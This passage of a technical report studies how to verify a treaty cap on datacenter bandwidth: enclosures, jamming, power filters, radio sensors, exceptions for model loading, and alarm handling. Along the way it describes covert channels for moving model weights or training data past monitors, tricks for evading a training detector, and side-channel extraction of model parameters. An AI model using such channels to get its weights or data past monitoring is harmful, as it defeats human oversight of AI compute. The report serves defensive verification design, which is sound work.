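MIRI's report, published in May 2026 after three weeks of research, addresses both cases. It assumes that the prover is a state willing to hide equipment inside servers, in places where it expects even a trained inspector to miss it. The prover is again a covert adversary, which cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught.

MIRI would accept a few kilobits per second of hidden communication, because at 5 kbit/s a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take over three years to leave the building. Allowing this makes the defences much cheaper than trying to block every hidden bit. The limit is still far stricter than a bandwidth cap needs, because MIRI wants to protect network taps used to check what the chips are doing.

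If time were short, MIRI would first deal with radio emission from ordinary parts and signals on power lines, because they need no hidden equipment. That order makes sense for taps, but checks on a bandwidth cap should probably start with installed transmitters, since only those have come close to the speeds that matter.

The plan starts with guards, cameras and surprise inspections, without which the prover could simply disable the other defences or carry data out on a flash drive. Inspectors then look for hidden equipment, barriers and filters weaken any signal, jammers add noise, and sensors listen for whatever remains. The last three rely on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate that any channel can carry:

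*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal at the receiver, and *N* is the power of the noise there. No encoding can exceed this rate. Slow effects such as heat have a tiny *B*, so MIRI largely ignores them. For faster channels, the verifier has to make *S* smaller or *N* larger.

Engineers measure these changes in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB is a factor of 100 and 60 dB a factor of a million. MIRI calculates that limiting a 1 GHz-wide radio band to 1 kbit/s requires a signal 62 dB weaker than the noise. By the same formula, limiting it to 10 Mbit/s requires a signal only 22 dB weaker. A verifier who cares only about joint training can therefore tolerate a signal 10,000 times stronger.

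### Metal around the pod

Metal blocks radio because the wave drives electric currents in the surface, and these use up its energy. At 800 MHz, a wave loses about 9 dB for every 7 micrometres of steel. A sheet 1 millimetre thick is about 140 times that depth, so the loss is roughly

140 × 9 dB ≈ 1,260 dB.

Almost no radio signal gets through the metal sheet of a shielded enclosure, so the leaks are at doors, vents and cables. According to MIRI, tests suggest that some enclosures built to an NSA standard attenuate signals by 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, even with their openings included.

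The following original calculation illustrates how much shielding a cap might need. A hidden transmitter sends 0.1 watts at 5 GHz, about as much as a Wi-Fi device, over a band 1 GHz wide. The receiver is 10 metres away, neither antenna is directional, and the only noise is thermal noise in the receiver. With nothing in the way, the signal loses about 66 dB over that distance and arrives about 38 dB above the noise.

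| Total shielding | Signal compared with noise | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 dB stronger | 12 Gbit/s |
| 40 dB | 2 dB weaker | 660 Mbit/s |
| 60 dB | 22 dB weaker | 8 Mbit/s |
| 100 dB | 62 dB weaker | 0.8 kbit/s |

A signal between two pods has to pass through both enclosures, so a modest 30 dB of shielding on each would keep this link below 10 Mbit/s. Directional antennas could offset about 40 dB of that shielding, and each enclosure would then need about 50 dB. Real links would be slower than the table's figures, because no receiver reaches the theoretical limit and a datacenter adds noise.

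Reaching even 50 dB around working AI racks could be difficult, because they need a lot of air, water and electricity. MIRI proposes a cheap sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks. Air and cables would pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and metal honeycomb would cover the vents. The honeycomb's narrow tubes let air through, but a radio wave can't travel along a tube much narrower than half its wavelength. A 5 GHz wave is 6 centimetres long, so honeycomb stops it easily. A 60 GHz wave is 5 millimetres long and could pass through tubes 4 millimetres wide, so the verifier would need finer honeycomb or another defence to block it.

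Inspectors can test an enclosure by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much of the signal escapes. They should do this with the doors, cables and pipes in their normal positions, and repeat it after major repairs. A worn door seal could affect leakage more than the thickness of the walls does.

*ODINI* (2018) describes how slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal. Xiao and colleagues sent data at 72 bit/s from a GPU inside a Faraday cage to a sensor in a nearby drawer. But only low frequencies get through. MIRI cites measurements in which a centimetre of copper barely weakened fields below 200 Hz but completely blocked them by 100 kHz. This keeps such channels slow, so a verifier enforcing only the cap can ignore them.

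Opaque sheets between racks also stop lasers, infrared signals and blinking lights. An optical fibre is much harder to deal with because it can pass through any opening wide enough for it, gives off no radio signal, and isn't affected by shielding or jamming. An enclosure reduces the number of places to search, because a fibre from the pod has to leave through a duct, pipe, cable or hole. Inspectors can check a few openings much more thoroughly than a whole hall.

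Vibrations in a fibre can also carry data. Commercial instruments already measure vibrations along kilometres of fibre, and MIRI expects that specialised equipment could carry megabits per second this way. The verifier's device at the edge of the pod can stop the vibrations from getting through on the declared fibre by reading the permitted signal and retransmitting it with new light, which it should do anyway to block extra colours. For a pod that only serves models, this conversion needs a handful of transceivers.

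### Jamming

A jammer adds noise instead of weakening the signal. MIRI would put one or more jammers inside each enclosure and aim them at the racks. The noise has to be random so that the prover's receiver can't predict and subtract it. The verifier knows the noise it produces, so its sensor can subtract that noise and check for any remaining signal. Researchers have suppressed 39 dB of jamming this way with ordinary radios. Alternatively, the sensor can listen while the jammer pauses at random moments, too briefly for a hidden transmitter to react.

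The jammer has to cover every frequency the prover might use, because a sensible prover would choose the one it covered worst. Spreading the same power over 100 GHz instead of 1 GHz leaves a hundredth as much noise at each frequency. Ordinary random noise also works less well against Zhan and colleagues' channel, because their receiver concentrates the clock signal while spreading out the noise. They suggest jamming with noise that imitates the clock's pattern.

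Some defences in this literature don't suit a treaty. Zhan and colleagues suggest running a program that uses memory irregularly, and *PowerHammer* suggests random workloads to disguise changes in power draw. These could protect an owner from spies, but a prover who wanted to send secret messages would turn them off.

An agreement that relied on jamming would also need legal exemptions, because US law generally forbids private companies to operate jammers and many other countries have similar rules. MIRI does not analyze the law but notes that the enclosure would keep most of the noise inside. It expects the noise to be harmless to the servers, though nobody seems to have tested this on a full AI rack. The noise might also interfere with the radio monitors that could detect tampering inside server cases.

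The prover has another reason to object to the jammer: it is a foreign transmitter beside the prover's most valuable chips, and a rigged one could hide stolen data in its noise. For a bandwidth cap, it would be simpler to build good enclosures on both sides and leave out jamming unless tests showed that the enclosures leaked too much.

### Power cables, pipes and racks

Power cables have to pass through the enclosure, and they can also carry data. A filter lets the slow rise and fall of the mains voltage through but blocks faster changes. Power-line adapters use frequencies in the megahertz range, so a good filter stops them easily.

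Slower signals are harder to filter out. MIRI explains that a filter can't block everything just above the mains frequency without wasting power, and that even filters built for TEMPEST protection usually let through signals of several kilohertz. The signals in *PowerHammer* stayed below 24 kHz, a range most filters don't block. If a filter leaves a 10 kHz band open and the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, one cable could carry about 67 kbit/s. The 64 cables in MIRI's eight racks could together carry up to 4.3 Mbit/s.

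That rate is far too high for MIRI's target, so MIRI would add noise to each cable to reduce it to tens of bits per second. Filters alone would probably be enough for a bandwidth cap. One rack has about eight of these cables, which together could carry roughly 0.5 Mbit/s, well under 10 Mbit/s.

Cooling pipes conduct electricity and carry sound well. MIRI suggests connecting the pipes and the water to the enclosure's electrical ground, and letting the water fall through air into a tank. The air gap interrupts sound and voltage signals, and a transparent tank would also reveal a cable hidden in the water. This seems workable in principle, but many cooling systems are sealed and pressurised. Opening the loop would require extra pumps and a way to keep the water clean, and MIRI doesn't price that work separately.

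Vibration between racks is easier to stop. The operator can leave an air gap between the racks and put soft mounts under them. A single metal panel reduces airborne ultrasound by about 88 dB, and each right-angle bend in a duct reduces it by another 15 to 25 dB. Cankaya also suggests playing random noise in the hall, which would drown out hidden sound signals at negligible cost, although technicians might need ear protection.

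MIRI considers a prover who tunnels under the building and drills into the servers from below. It suggests putting a plate of tempered glass under each rack, because drilling into the plate would shatter it.

### Listening for hidden transmitters

Sensors can't stop a transmission, but they can help inspectors find its source. According to *Side Channels*, the better receivers used by professional bug hunters cover roughly 10 kHz to 3 GHz and take about half a minute per sweep. That range leaves out 5 GHz Wi-Fi and 60 GHz radio, so a datacenter would need instruments that cover much higher frequencies. Receivers can also miss short bursts that fall between sweeps. In an office, the biggest problem is that bugs can imitate mobile phones, but a datacenter can ban phones and all other radios, so any strong signal would be suspicious.

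Bug hunters also use a nonlinear junction detector, which sends out a weak radio signal and picks up the distorted echo that transistors produce. It can find a hidden device in a wall or an empty duct. It is nearly useless inside a server, where thousands of legitimate parts produce the same echo, so finding a transmitter there still requires opening the machine.

Datacenter noise makes weak signals harder to receive, but also harder for the verifier to find. In the shielding example, a signal 22 dB weaker than the noise could still carry 8 Mbit/s while raising the total radio power in the band by only about 0.6 percent. A sensor in a quiet room could detect that increase by averaging for a second. In a working hall, the background noise probably changes by more than that whenever a group of servers starts a new task. Subtracting the jammer's noise doesn't solve this, because the verifier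 can't predict what the servers will emit. *NoiseHopper* describes a channel designed to be harder to spot in the radio spectrum, although it puts the data rates of earlier radio channels other than BitJabber at no more than 1,000 bit/s.

The sensor should therefore sit inside the enclosure, close to the racks, where a hidden transmitter's signal is strongest. A prover who wants a fast link through the metal has to transmit at high power, which makes detection easier. MIRI also suggests keeping the sensor's full sensitivity secret, so the prover can't be sure how weak a signal must be to escape detection. This could deter cheating, but it conflicts with the prover's need to know exactly what a foreign device can record.

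An antenna installed to look for hidden links could also help a verifier steal the model. In *Graphics Peeping Unit*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues picked up signals from GPU memory clocks more than 6 metres away and identified, with up to 93 percent accuracy, the websites a user visited. *Kraken* (2026) describes inferring a model's parameters from a GPU's radio emissions and extends the method to language models and to antennas farther from the chip. The recordings should therefore stay in the building, and the verifier should receive only an alarm with the time, frequency and rack, sent through a link that the prover can watch.

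### Costs and open questions

MIRI estimates that parts for the whole setup would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight Nvidia racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. For a hall of 100,000 GPUs, that comes to roughly $6 million to $26 million. The raw steel for one enclosure costs about $310 to $445. The power filters are probably the most expensive part, but makers currently build most of them to order, and MIRI couldn't establish what they would cost in bulk.

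The estimate leaves out guards and inspections. Each rack costs about $4 million, so destroying ten to search for hidden parts would cost about $40 million, more than all the defensive equipment in the hall. MIRI is unsure whether such a search would favour the inspector or a state that had prepared for it.

The size of MIRI's enclosure is a problem for Lucid Computing's design, in which each rack is its own pod. The enclosure holds eight racks, separated mainly by sheet metal. If the sheets let signals through, the eight pods could secretly work together and hold eight times as much of the model as one pod could. The verifier would have to enclose each rack separately, which would cost more, or the agreement would have to treat all eight as one pod.

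MIRI believes that its list of possible channels is complete, but calls this a strong claim and asks for criticism. Researchers are still finding new ways to send signals. *SPECTER* (October 2026) described one that switches power to a USB device on and off. It needs a suitable device plugged into the computer, so it wouldn't work in a server with empty USB ports. Any new method still has to use radio, light, sound, a conductor or some other physical path, so a barrier that blocks the path works even if the verifier doesn't know the method.

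Nobody has built the full setup, and MIRI recommends building a prototype and having specialists try to defeat it. For a bandwidth cap, the most useful test would be to hide commercial radios and fibres in some working racks and see how many the inspectors find.

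## Running the facility under the cap and handling alarms

A datacenter under the cap still has to load models, update software and serve customers, and some of this work needs more bandwidth than the cap allows. The operator may be unable to run its business without any exceptions, but a cheater can pass off training data as routine traffic if the parties grant exceptions carelessly.

### Loading a model

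Loading a model causes the most trouble. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, a text service that normally used about a hundredth of the 1 MB/s limit broke it while the model was loading. The 6 TB model in Lucid Computing's example would take much longer to load:

| Limit on the uplink | Time to load 6 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 13 hours |
| 1 MB/s | About 70 days |
| 2 GB per hour | 125 days |
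| 1 Mbit/s | About a year and a half |

At 1 Gbit/s, an operator could change models without an exception to the cap, because the pod has about 17 TB of CPU memory and could load a new model there while the old one kept serving users. Unplanned restarts are a bigger problem. The pod may have only 4 TB of fast storage, too little to hold the model, so a rack that loses power would have to fetch all the weights again. If a pod of 256 GPUs earns $100,000 a day, each restart of a 72-GPU rack costs about $16,000 in lost revenue.

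The stricter limits make some exception unavoidable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest averaging traffic over a longer period, allowing occasional bursts, or sending models through a server that the verifier trusts.

The simplest change is a longer averaging window, but it weakens a low cap much more than a high one, and operators need it most under a low cap. Fitting a 6 TB burst under an average of 1 MB/s requires a window of about 70 days and a limiter with a 6 TB credit bucket. Over 90 days, a full bucket would raise the most a pod could transfer by 77 percent under a 1 MB/s cap, but by only 0.6 percent under a 1 Gbit/s cap. A cheater could also use the burst for training, since 6 TB is enough for about 128 of the compressed 47 GB updates that pods might exchange when each holds a complete model.

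The parties could instead allow fast traffic in one direction. This would suit loading a model, which only brings data into the pod, but pods that train together must also send updates out. The operator could add a fast incoming cable with an optical isolator, and the pod could report missing data through its capped uplink. Cankaya would also leave the laser out of the receiving end of the link, in case a signal could leak back through the isolator.

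This exception is safe only if the outgoing cap is low. At 1 Gbit/s, a compressed update could leave a pod within minutes. Ordinary computers outside the pods could then average the updates and return the result through the fast cable. In reinforcement learning, one pod could send out new weights slowly, and the fast cables could then deliver copies to hundreds of other pods at once. The agreement would therefore have to limit how often each pod may use its fast cable, perhaps with a switch that inspectors can see.

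A loading server gives the verifier more control. The operator sends it the model, and the server confirms that the model is allowed before forwarding it at full speed. But this puts the weights, the prover's most valuable secret, on a machine that the verifier trusts but the prover may not. It also gives up one of the main advantages of a bandwidth cap, that the verifier never needs access to the weights.

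Hashes could solve much of this problem. The server could forward any file whose hash is on an agreed list, and the parties could add only a few hashes each month. Joint training changes the weights constantly, so this limit would block frequent updates without anyone examining the files. A cheater could still distribute one update with each new hash. For a strict cap, this combination looks better than a long window or an unrestricted incoming cable.

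The same server could deliver software updates. A 20 GB package takes less than three minutes at 1 Gbit/s but more than five hours at 1 MB/s. Since every pod can use the same package, the verifier has to approve only one hash for the whole hall.

### Agents and long conversations

Lucid Computing expects the greatest burden on AI developers to come from a rule that pods may only run the model. Many AI agents search the web or execute code. Under this rule, the model would instead write a short structured request, and a program outside the pod would carry it out. The result would return as a new prompt through the random router, so the pod would never open an internet connection.

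The new prompt will usually reach a different pod, which has no record of the conversation, so the program has to resend everything. If an agent makes 100 searches and each adds 1,000 tokens, a pod that kept the conversation in memory would read about 100,000 tokens in total. With random routing, the pods together would read about 5 million. Lucid Computing's cap already allows for the extra traffic, but the repeated reading uses computing time that the operator could otherwise sell. Lucid Computing says the effect on performance needs more research.

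Moving the stored context between pods would be too slow to help. As a model processes text, it saves intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, these take up about half a megabyte per token, or 50 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Moving 50 GB at 1 Gbit/s takes almost seven minutes, while sending the text itself takes a few milliseconds. Operators who use separate machines to process prompts and generate responses would have to keep both in the same pod.

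Lucid Computing expects ordinary text generation and classification to adapt to the rule fairly easily. The rule would be much harder on researchers who debug programs interactively, install software as they go or read directly from large datasets. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that experiments account for a significant amount of chip use. To continue permitted experiments, a company would probably need separate machines, and the agreement would need another way to check them.

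Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth to protect its model weights. In a May 2025 report, it said that the limits had forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. It was still working to reduce exceptions to its security controls in general. Anthropic had strong reasons to make those controls work, so a verifier should expect at least as many requests for exceptions from an operator who resents the cap.

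### Choosing what to measure

Lucid Computing's one-minute window prevents large bursts, but it can delay ordinary peaks in demand. A longer window lets those peaks through and makes little difference to the total a pod can send over a three-month training run.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set alarms on both the transfer rate (1 MB/s) and the hourly total (2 GB). A rate alarm is suited to bursts, and a total to slow, steady transfers. The IAEA's safeguards glossary makes a similar distinction for nuclear material between abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up.

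The limits can flag honest work and miss cheating. The prototype's image generator stayed below the rate limit, but an hour at its peak of 0.7 MB/s would have sent 2.5 GB and set off the 2 GB hourly alarm. A cheater who stayed just under 2 GB an hour could send 48 GB a day, enough for one 47 GB update. Nobody has shown that pods can train well together with only one exchange a day, and a monthly limit based on each pod's normal traffic would make even daily exchanges difficult. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also recommend fitting the limits closely to the work a cluster does.

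The prototype's 15-second sampling is often enough when a limiter enforces a hard cap, because the limiter holds back excess data even between readings. A rate alarm needs more frequent sampling because it can miss bursts between readings. On the test cluster's 12 GB/s cable, a ten-second burst could carry 120 GB, and the hourly alarm would detect it only after the data had crossed.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that sampling every millisecond would add a lot of cost and complexity. They found alarms based on volume much more reliable than those based on momentary rates. A monitor that subtracts each reading of a running byte count from the next counts all the data that moved between readings, but it can't show exactly when the data moved.

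### From an alarm to a finding

With a working limiter on the uplink, the verifier should rarely see too much traffic there. Most alarms will come from radio sensors, broken seals or byte counts that don't match. Suppose the network cards in a rack report sending 40 GB in an hour, while the limiter counts only 5 GB. The other 35 GB may have travelled between trays in the same rack, which the rule allows. It is also possible that a counter is faulty or that someone has connected an undeclared cable to the rack's internal switch.

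A mismatch alone doesn't reveal whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. Accepting every excuse would weaken deterrence, but the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to learn from testing which faults are common, then agree on a series of disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the details open.

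Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity that could supply much of it. Applied to the missing 35 GB, they might work like this:

| Response | What happens | Cost to the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The prover supplies the switch's byte count for each socket | A few numbers |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors trace the switch's cables, review recent video and check nearby racks | Staff time and access to the racks |
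| More intrusive checks | Inspectors open the trays, and approved staff examine traffic records | Some confidential information |
| Precautionary pause | The operator switches off the rack until the inspectors finish | About $28,000 a day in lost revenue |
| Partial penalty | The other parties impose a limited penalty if serious doubt remains | Whatever the agreement sets |

The request for clarification should resolve most cases. If the switch's counts show that the data stayed in the rack, inspectors can confirm this by attaching their own counter for a day. If they suspect a faulty device, they can replace it and see whether the mismatch disappears. In the meantime, the rack should stay sealed so that nobody can remove the evidence.

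Baker and colleagues suggest that people who already work for the prover could examine confidential records before anyone from the verifier does. They describe a pause as an emergency measure because of its cost. At the same revenue per GPU, switching off a hall of 100,000 GPUs would cost about $39 million a day, so the parties should be able to pause single racks. Each step also needs a deadline, because otherwise a prover could finish a three-month training run while the parties were still corresponding.

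A partial penalty is meant for a prover who commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. It would have to be mild, since the prover might be innocent. More frequent inspections or the loss of the fast loading cable would be reasonable.

The verifier can abuse this procedure too. Each step gives inspectors more access, so a verifier who wants the prover's secrets has a reason to invent anomalies. Limiting how many investigations the verifier may open without finding anything, and appointing a neutral chair for disputes, would help.

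### What arms-control bodies do

Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of qualified experts to deal with ambiguities before they become political crises. The United States and the Soviet Union created such a body, the Standing Consultative Commission, in 1972. One early dispute concerned shelters that American crews had placed over missile silos during construction. The shelters made the silos harder to observe by satellite, and after Soviet complaints, the United States made them smaller.

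The commission was less successful with a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American officials argued from 1983 that its location broke the treaty limiting missile defences, while Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. A commission can resolve misunderstandings, but it can't force a government to admit a deliberate violation. A commission for datacenters would work better if inspectors had the right to enter the building, which they did not have at Krasnoyarsk.

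When the IAEA can't explain an anomaly, it may have to recount all the nuclear material at a site, which Baker and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. The equivalent in a datacenter would be to recheck every seal, cable, drive and chip in the affected area, which may be the only way to restore confidence after a serious break in the records.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that recognises training from readings such as a GPU's power draw and memory use. On runs it had not seen, it recognised 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work.

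Suppose that a similar detector works equally well on whole pods, and that the verifier uses it once on each of 10,000 pods:

| Pods secretly training | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 306 | 0 percent |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3 percent |
| 440 | 435 | 293 | 60 percent |

If ten pods are cheating, an inspector who follows up a random alarm from a single check of 30 seconds of readings has about a 3 percent chance of finding a real case. If the verifier treated every 30-second period as a separate test, it would get almost 900,000 false alarms a day.

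As with inspections, adding a different kind of evidence helps more than repeating the first test, because an honest pod with an unusual workload might set off the same detector every time. If a second test wrongly flags 1 percent of honest pods, detects 90 percent of cheating ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the first, requiring both tests to raise an alarm leaves about nine real cases and three false ones.

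Users can adjust how readily Rahman and Tajdari's detector raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms than a cloud company would, in order to catch every training run. This makes sense when a regulator is examining one suspicious facility, but a verifier that accepts too many false alarms across thousands of pods won't have time to investigate the real ones. The IAEA faced the same trade-off. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, its advisers in 1977 recommended numerical goals for the probability of a false alarm as well as for the probability and speed of detection. The agency accepted these goals as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

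The parties can also set a limit on unexplained faults. If each of 1,389 pods averages one innocent fault a year, the hall should have about 342 in 90 days. Random variation would rarely take the total above 400, so a higher total could automatically trigger a wider investigation. A cheater who disguised 100 violations as faults would probably exceed the limit, but one who disguised 20 probably wouldn't, so investigators would still have to look for patterns, such as several faults in the same row of racks.

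### Testing the whole arrangement

The parties could find many of these problems in a red-team trial, in which specialists play the cheater and try to defeat the system. The specialists would need to test the whole system as well as each device. A cheater could combine weaknesses, for instance by faking a fault to get a rack opened, adding a radio during the repair and blaming the resulting alarm on the new part.

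Rahman and Tajdari's study offers a useful format. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of tricks for hiding training and retrained their detector after each round. They tested the detector on each family after training it without that family. In the last round, the attackers could examine the detector's inner workings, and the previous version caught as few as 6 percent of attempts, depending on the trick. After retraining on other attacks, the detector caught 43 to 87 percent of attempts with tricks it had not seen. The study assumes that the operator can't falsify the readings, and a full trial would have to test that assumption too.

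No agreed standard exists for a trial of the bandwidth cap. The following would be a demanding but reasonable one:

| Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Serve ordinary users for three months | Investigators explain every alarm without wrongly finding a violation |
| Hide cables, fibres and radios in some racks | Inspectors find at least 90 percent of links faster than 10 Mbit/s within a month |
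| Train through the permitted uplink, using every exception | Training runs at least 100 times slower than normal |
| Mix real faults with disguised violations | A panel that doesn't know the answers separates them reliably |
| Steal the prover's data through the verifier's equipment | Nothing beyond the agreed information gets out |

To have 95 percent confidence that inspectors find at least 90 percent of hidden links, the organisers would need to hide 29 and see the inspectors find them all. For a detection rate of at least 95 percent, the number rises to 59. The links should differ, because finding 29 copies of one device shows only that inspectors can find that device. Some racks should also contain no link, so that inspectors can't succeed by reporting a link in every rack.

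The trial should also measure the burden on the operator. Cankaya expects that verification must cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent, to be politically and commercially acceptable. The parts for limiters and shielding appear to cost less than 1 percent. Delays, repeated reading and lost research could cost much more, and that amount can only be measured in a trial with real customers.

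By December 2026, nobody appeared to have published the results of a trial like this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin listed even simple red-teaming as future work. Lucid Computing was building a proof of concept and planned to let specialists attack it at a partner's cluster in the following months.
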